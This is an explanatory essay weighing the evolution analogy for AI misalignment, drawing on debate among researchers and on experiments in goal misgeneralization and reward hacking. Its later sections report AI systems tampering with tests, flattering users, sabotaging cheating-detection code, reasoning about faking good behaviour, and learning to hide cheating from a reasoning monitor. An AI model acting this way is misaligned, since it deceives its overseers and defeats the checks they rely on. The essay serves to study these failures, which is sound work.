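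The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz doesn't find this reassuring. He argues that if what a mind wants depends on the details of its rewards and data, developers have a problem, because they change both with every new model. Pope answers that this dependence gives developers control, since they choose the rewards and the data. Both accept the dependence but disagree about whether developers can predict what a given set of rewards and data will produce.

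Pope also uses the loss of learning at death to explain the sudden rise in human abilities. Once culture preserved even a small part of what each generation learned, progress no longer depended on genetic change. AI developers already preserve what a network learns, so he sees no reason to expect a similar jump in AI. The AI researcher Jan Kulveit objects that nobody understands the rise of culture well enough to say this. Animals could already learn from their parents by imitation. In parts of a monkey's brain, about a tenth of the neurons fire both when the monkey does something and when it sees the same thing done. It would be surprising if animals with this ability had missed such a large gain from passing on what they learned. Culture may instead have been a new kind of search, which found things like fire and trade, and a similar process could start among AI systems.

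Kulveit's objection weakens Pope's forecast about speed more than it weakens his point about desires. Kulveit also doubts that human evolution supports strong conclusions about AI. He notes that selection kept brains mostly aligned with fitness in every species except ours.

In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (2025), Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu agree with Pope that gradient descent is more like learning in a brain than like natural selection. Someone who grows up where everyone condemns lending money at interest will very probably condemn it too. In cases like this, they argue, "You do get what you train for." All three run Mechanize, a start-up that aims to automate work with AI, so they have a stake in the answer.

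Yudkowsky and Soares agree that the two processes differ but draw the opposite conclusion. *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species* points out that the human genome holds only about 750 megabytes. The parameters of Llama 3.1 405B, a language model released in 2024, take up about 800 gigabytes at two bytes each, roughly a thousand times as much. Gradient descent therefore has room to encode a complete guide to when lying is safe. Natural selection didn't, so it sometimes produced people who really care about honesty.

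Both sides have a point, because the extra control is over behaviour. It should make a system behave well more reliably in situations like those it trained on, as Barnett and colleagues expect. But it doesn't determine the motive behind the good behaviour, which could matter a great deal in a new situation. Yudkowsky and Soares are also guessing about people, though, since nobody has shown that honest people exist because the genome had limited space.

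### The differences, and which way they point

Max Harms, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Soares is president, defends the analogy against a philosophy blogger who asked what the AI equivalent of liking sex would be. His suggested equivalents are being polite, ending replies with a question, and getting people to press the like button. These tend to go with good performance in training but would be bad ultimate goals. He also points out that reinforcement learning, like natural selection, rewards behavior rather than belief.

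Harms accepts one of the blogger's objections as important, that human designers can anticipate new situations and train for them. Kraus (2025) develops the same point in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, arguing that no engineer was overseeing evolution who could pause it, run clever tests and make changes. Harms doubts that developers will anticipate enough. He imagines a human mind that runs on a computer and has edited itself to want only accounting work. Almost nothing in a language model's training would prepare it to treat such a being well, just as nothing in our ancestors' lives prepared them for condoms.

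| | Human evolution | AI training | Effect on the argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is selected | Genes, which build a brain that learns its own desires | The parameters that produce the behaviour | Weakens it |
| How much feedback | A few bits of information per generation | A correction to every parameter after each batch of data | Weakens it for familiar situations |
| Can the designer look inside? | There is no designer | Developers can pause, test and partly read the network | Weakens it if they act on what they find |
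| Can the learner represent the objective? | Nobody had the idea of genetic fitness until recently | A language model can describe what its developers want | Could go either way |
| How far does use depart from training? | Little for a long time, then a great deal | Constantly, though developers can retrain | Strengthens it if abilities jump |

Our ancestors could not have wanted inclusive fitness, because they had no concept of it and knew too little to pursue it. A language model can explain honesty and kindness before developers train it to be helpful, so training might attach its goals directly to those ideas. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that a system can understand something without wanting it, just as a sober person can predict what drunk people will say. A system that understands its developers' aims can also understand their tests, and might aim to pass the tests instead.

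Reading a model's reasoning can also go wrong. In 2025 Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI monitored a model that was learning to cheat on programming tasks. A second model that could read the first one's written reasoning caught 95% of the cheating, compared with 60% for one that saw only its actions. But when the researchers penalised the model for writing about cheating, it learned to cheat without writing about it. Natural selection had no access to human reasoning, so developers can't learn from human evolution how to use their access to a model's.

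### Did selection fail with humans?

Some critics deny that humans are an example of selection failing to produce what it selected for. *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target* argues that selection never optimised anyone for fitness. Someone who breeds moths to be pale is selecting for paleness, and fitness only measures how strong that selection is. Similarly, selection favoured people who liked sex, wanted children and looked after them, and people still do all three. Foragers kept their families small long before modern contraception, partly by infanticide. An AI system that developers always select for the same thing should therefore pursue it more reliably than people pursue fitness.

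This is a reasonable description of selection, but it doesn't make AI training easier to predict. A reward also strengthens whichever traits happen to produce high scores, and the developer doesn't know in advance which traits those are. Unlike a moth breeder, who can see that a moth is pale, a developer who wants an honest system can see only that its answers look honest.

Jacob Cannell argues in *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* that if selection's objective is to have many copies of the genes, humans are one of its greatest successes, even if people who use condoms aren't trying to spread their genes. There are about 8 billion people and perhaps 200,000 chimpanzees, so humans outnumber their nearest relatives by about 40,000 to one.

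Commenters reply that selection favours genes that become more common relative to their rivals, not large populations. Gould and Lewontin's egg-doubling mutation, for example, spreads quickly but leaves the population no larger. By Cannell's measure the mutation achieves nothing, although selection is working normally. Farmed chickens, meanwhile, are a great success by his measure, since there are about three of them for every person.

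The right measure depends on what someone wants to learn about AI. We should compare the number of descendants people leave with the number they could leave to see whether minds keep to the original objective once they have new options. Most people now fall far short, as the Swedish couples with one or two children did. We can use population size to judge whether the process has ended in disaster by its own standard, and so far it hasn't. Cannell is right that a system could serve its makers' purposes without consciously aiming at them. But births per woman have fallen in every region of the world since 1950, so it is early to call the result stable.

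Robin Hanson objects in *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?* that the argument also applies to our human descendants, whom selection and culture will change. If nobody can predict what a mind will want after such a process, our descendants should frighten us as much as AI does. Hanson also doubts that we can influence AI systems only early on, since people might keep rewarding and correcting them for a long time.

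A comment under his post replies that random changes to an engine's blueprint will ruin the engine, but a knowledgeable engineer's changes need not. This is true, but most cultural change isn't made by engineers either. A better reply is that our descendants will start with human bodies and inborn rewards, which limit how much culture can change them. An AI system has neither, though it usually starts by learning from an enormous amount of human writing. Researchers can test how much that limits it.

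### Agents that learned the wrong goal

The first good experiments used small agents in simple video games. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents to play CoinRun, a game in which a character dodges enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agents still ran and jumped skilfully, but they generally ignored the coin and carried on to the end.

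This failure is easy to underestimate because an agent that ignores the coin often bumps into it by accident. *CoinRun* (2023) reports that an agent trained in the standard way got the coin in 59.13% of the test levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The small difference may only reflect the standard agent's greater skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

Langosco and colleagues also trained an agent to find a yellow line in a maze and then offered it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials. Training had not rewarded colour over shape, so the preference came from a bias in the network or the training method, and nobody could have predicted it from the reward.

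The experiment most like the human case involved keys and chests. The agent got a reward for each chest it opened, and each chest used up a key. In training, there were two chests for every key. When the researchers tested it with two keys for every chest, the agent routinely collected every key before opening the remaining chests, though the extra keys were useless. It had learned to seek keys when they were scarce, much as humans evolved a taste for sugar when sugar was scarce.

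The CoinRun failure was easy to reduce. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels, the agent became much better at going for it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the work and found that an agent whose training coins appeared anywhere in the last fifth of the level learned to find coins everywhere. A similar failure in a maze was harder to fix. Langosco and colleagues trained agents to find cheese in the top right corner, and the agents kept heading there when the cheese was somewhere else. Placing the cheese at random in an area near the corner during training helped, but the agents kept relying on its usual location until that area was quite large. In both games, the researchers already knew which two goals the agent might be confusing. The agents had also learned everything from the game, so they lacked the general knowledge that a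 language model has before its training focuses much on its goals.

### Language models and flawed rewards

With language models, the more common problem is a reward that measures the wrong thing. Researchers call it reward hacking when a system gets a high score without doing what its developers intended. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, lists examples such as padded answers, flattery, made-up reasoning, and agents that tamper with the tests that check their work.

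A well-known case of flattery came in April 2025, when OpenAI updated the model behind ChatGPT. Among other changes, it had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training reward. The new version praised bad ideas and agreed with users too readily, and OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later.

The model praised users because users tend to like praise and training rewarded what they liked, which can be explained without evolution. This is closer to the laboratory maxim "You get what you select for" than to Yudkowsky and Soares's claim that you don't get what you train for. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026), which returns to an older set of simple test worlds, concludes that such failures are "a structural consequence of optimizing proxy objectives with capable models" rather than an accident of particular training choices.

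In 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether a model that learns to game one reward also learns something broader. They gave a model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tests, such as making a program exit with a success signal before the tests run. They then trained it by reinforcement learning on real tasks from Anthropic's training, chosen because they could be cheated on.

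The model learned to cheat, as the researchers expected. At about the same point in training, it also began to misbehave in ways it had not been rewarded for. When they asked it to work on code for detecting this kind of cheating, it tried to sabotage the code 12% of the time. When they asked it simple questions, such as what its goals were, half of its responses included reasoning about how to fake good behaviour.

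Standard safety training on chat-style questions made the model behave well in chats, but the model still misbehaved on tasks where it acted more independently. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting worked better. It still cheated more than 99% of the time, but its other misbehaviour fell by 75% to 90%. So the same reward for the same cheating taught the model very different things, depending on whether it had been told that cheating was acceptable. Natural selection has no equivalent, because genes can't understand an explanation of why they are spreading.

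Instructions also matter after training. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) describes ImpossibleBench, a benchmark by Ziqian Zhong and colleagues in which each programming task contradicts its own tests, so a model can pass only by breaking a rule. On one version, OpenAI's GPT-5 cheated 76% of the time. On another, its cheating fell from about 90% to about 1% when it was clearly instructed to stop if the tests were wrong. A system that wanted passing scores above all else would probably not give them up so easily, though it might if the instructions suggested that someone was checking.

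*Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* says the field has no theory of when and why models cheat, so it borrows hypotheses from criminology. The evolutionary analogy doesn't supply that theory, because it gives a reason to expect wrong goals in some models but no way to work out which goals, which models, or how often.

### What each side should have predicted

Barnett and colleagues object that Yudkowsky and Soares's theory makes no testable predictions about existing systems. Millions of people give AI systems new tasks and tools every day, and they rarely catch one plotting to kill everyone. Yudkowsky and Soares can reply that a system would behave well until it had better options. If so, years of good behaviour are little evidence for either side.

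The complaint is fair when made against the strong claim, but not the modest one. Anyone who accepted the argument Hubinger and colleagues made in 2019 should have predicted that agents would sometimes competently pursue the wrong goal when it could not be distinguished from the right one during training. Langosco and colleagues found this two years later. Someone who thinks that you get what you train for should have predicted that a little varied data would do a lot to correct the goal. It did in CoinRun, but not in the maze with the cheese.

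MacDiarmid's experiment is harder for both sides to explain. People who expect behaviour to follow training closely should not have expected sabotage that nobody rewarded, or safety training that worked in chats but failed elsewhere. But a few words of permission removed most of the damage, which is surprising if AI systems develop strange goals that training can't control.

Yudkowsky and Soares count blackmail, flattery and cheating by AI systems as signs of "alien drives". Barnett and colleagues answer that these are all human vices, which a system could have picked up from human writing. But people have behaved in so many ways that a theory of "human drives" can also explain almost any result after the fact. To test the theories against each other, both sides would have to make predictions before the experiment. Researchers could train a model with a flawed reward, keep one kind of situation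 out of its training, such as a chance to edit its own tests, and ask both sides to predict how often it will misbehave there and what it will do.
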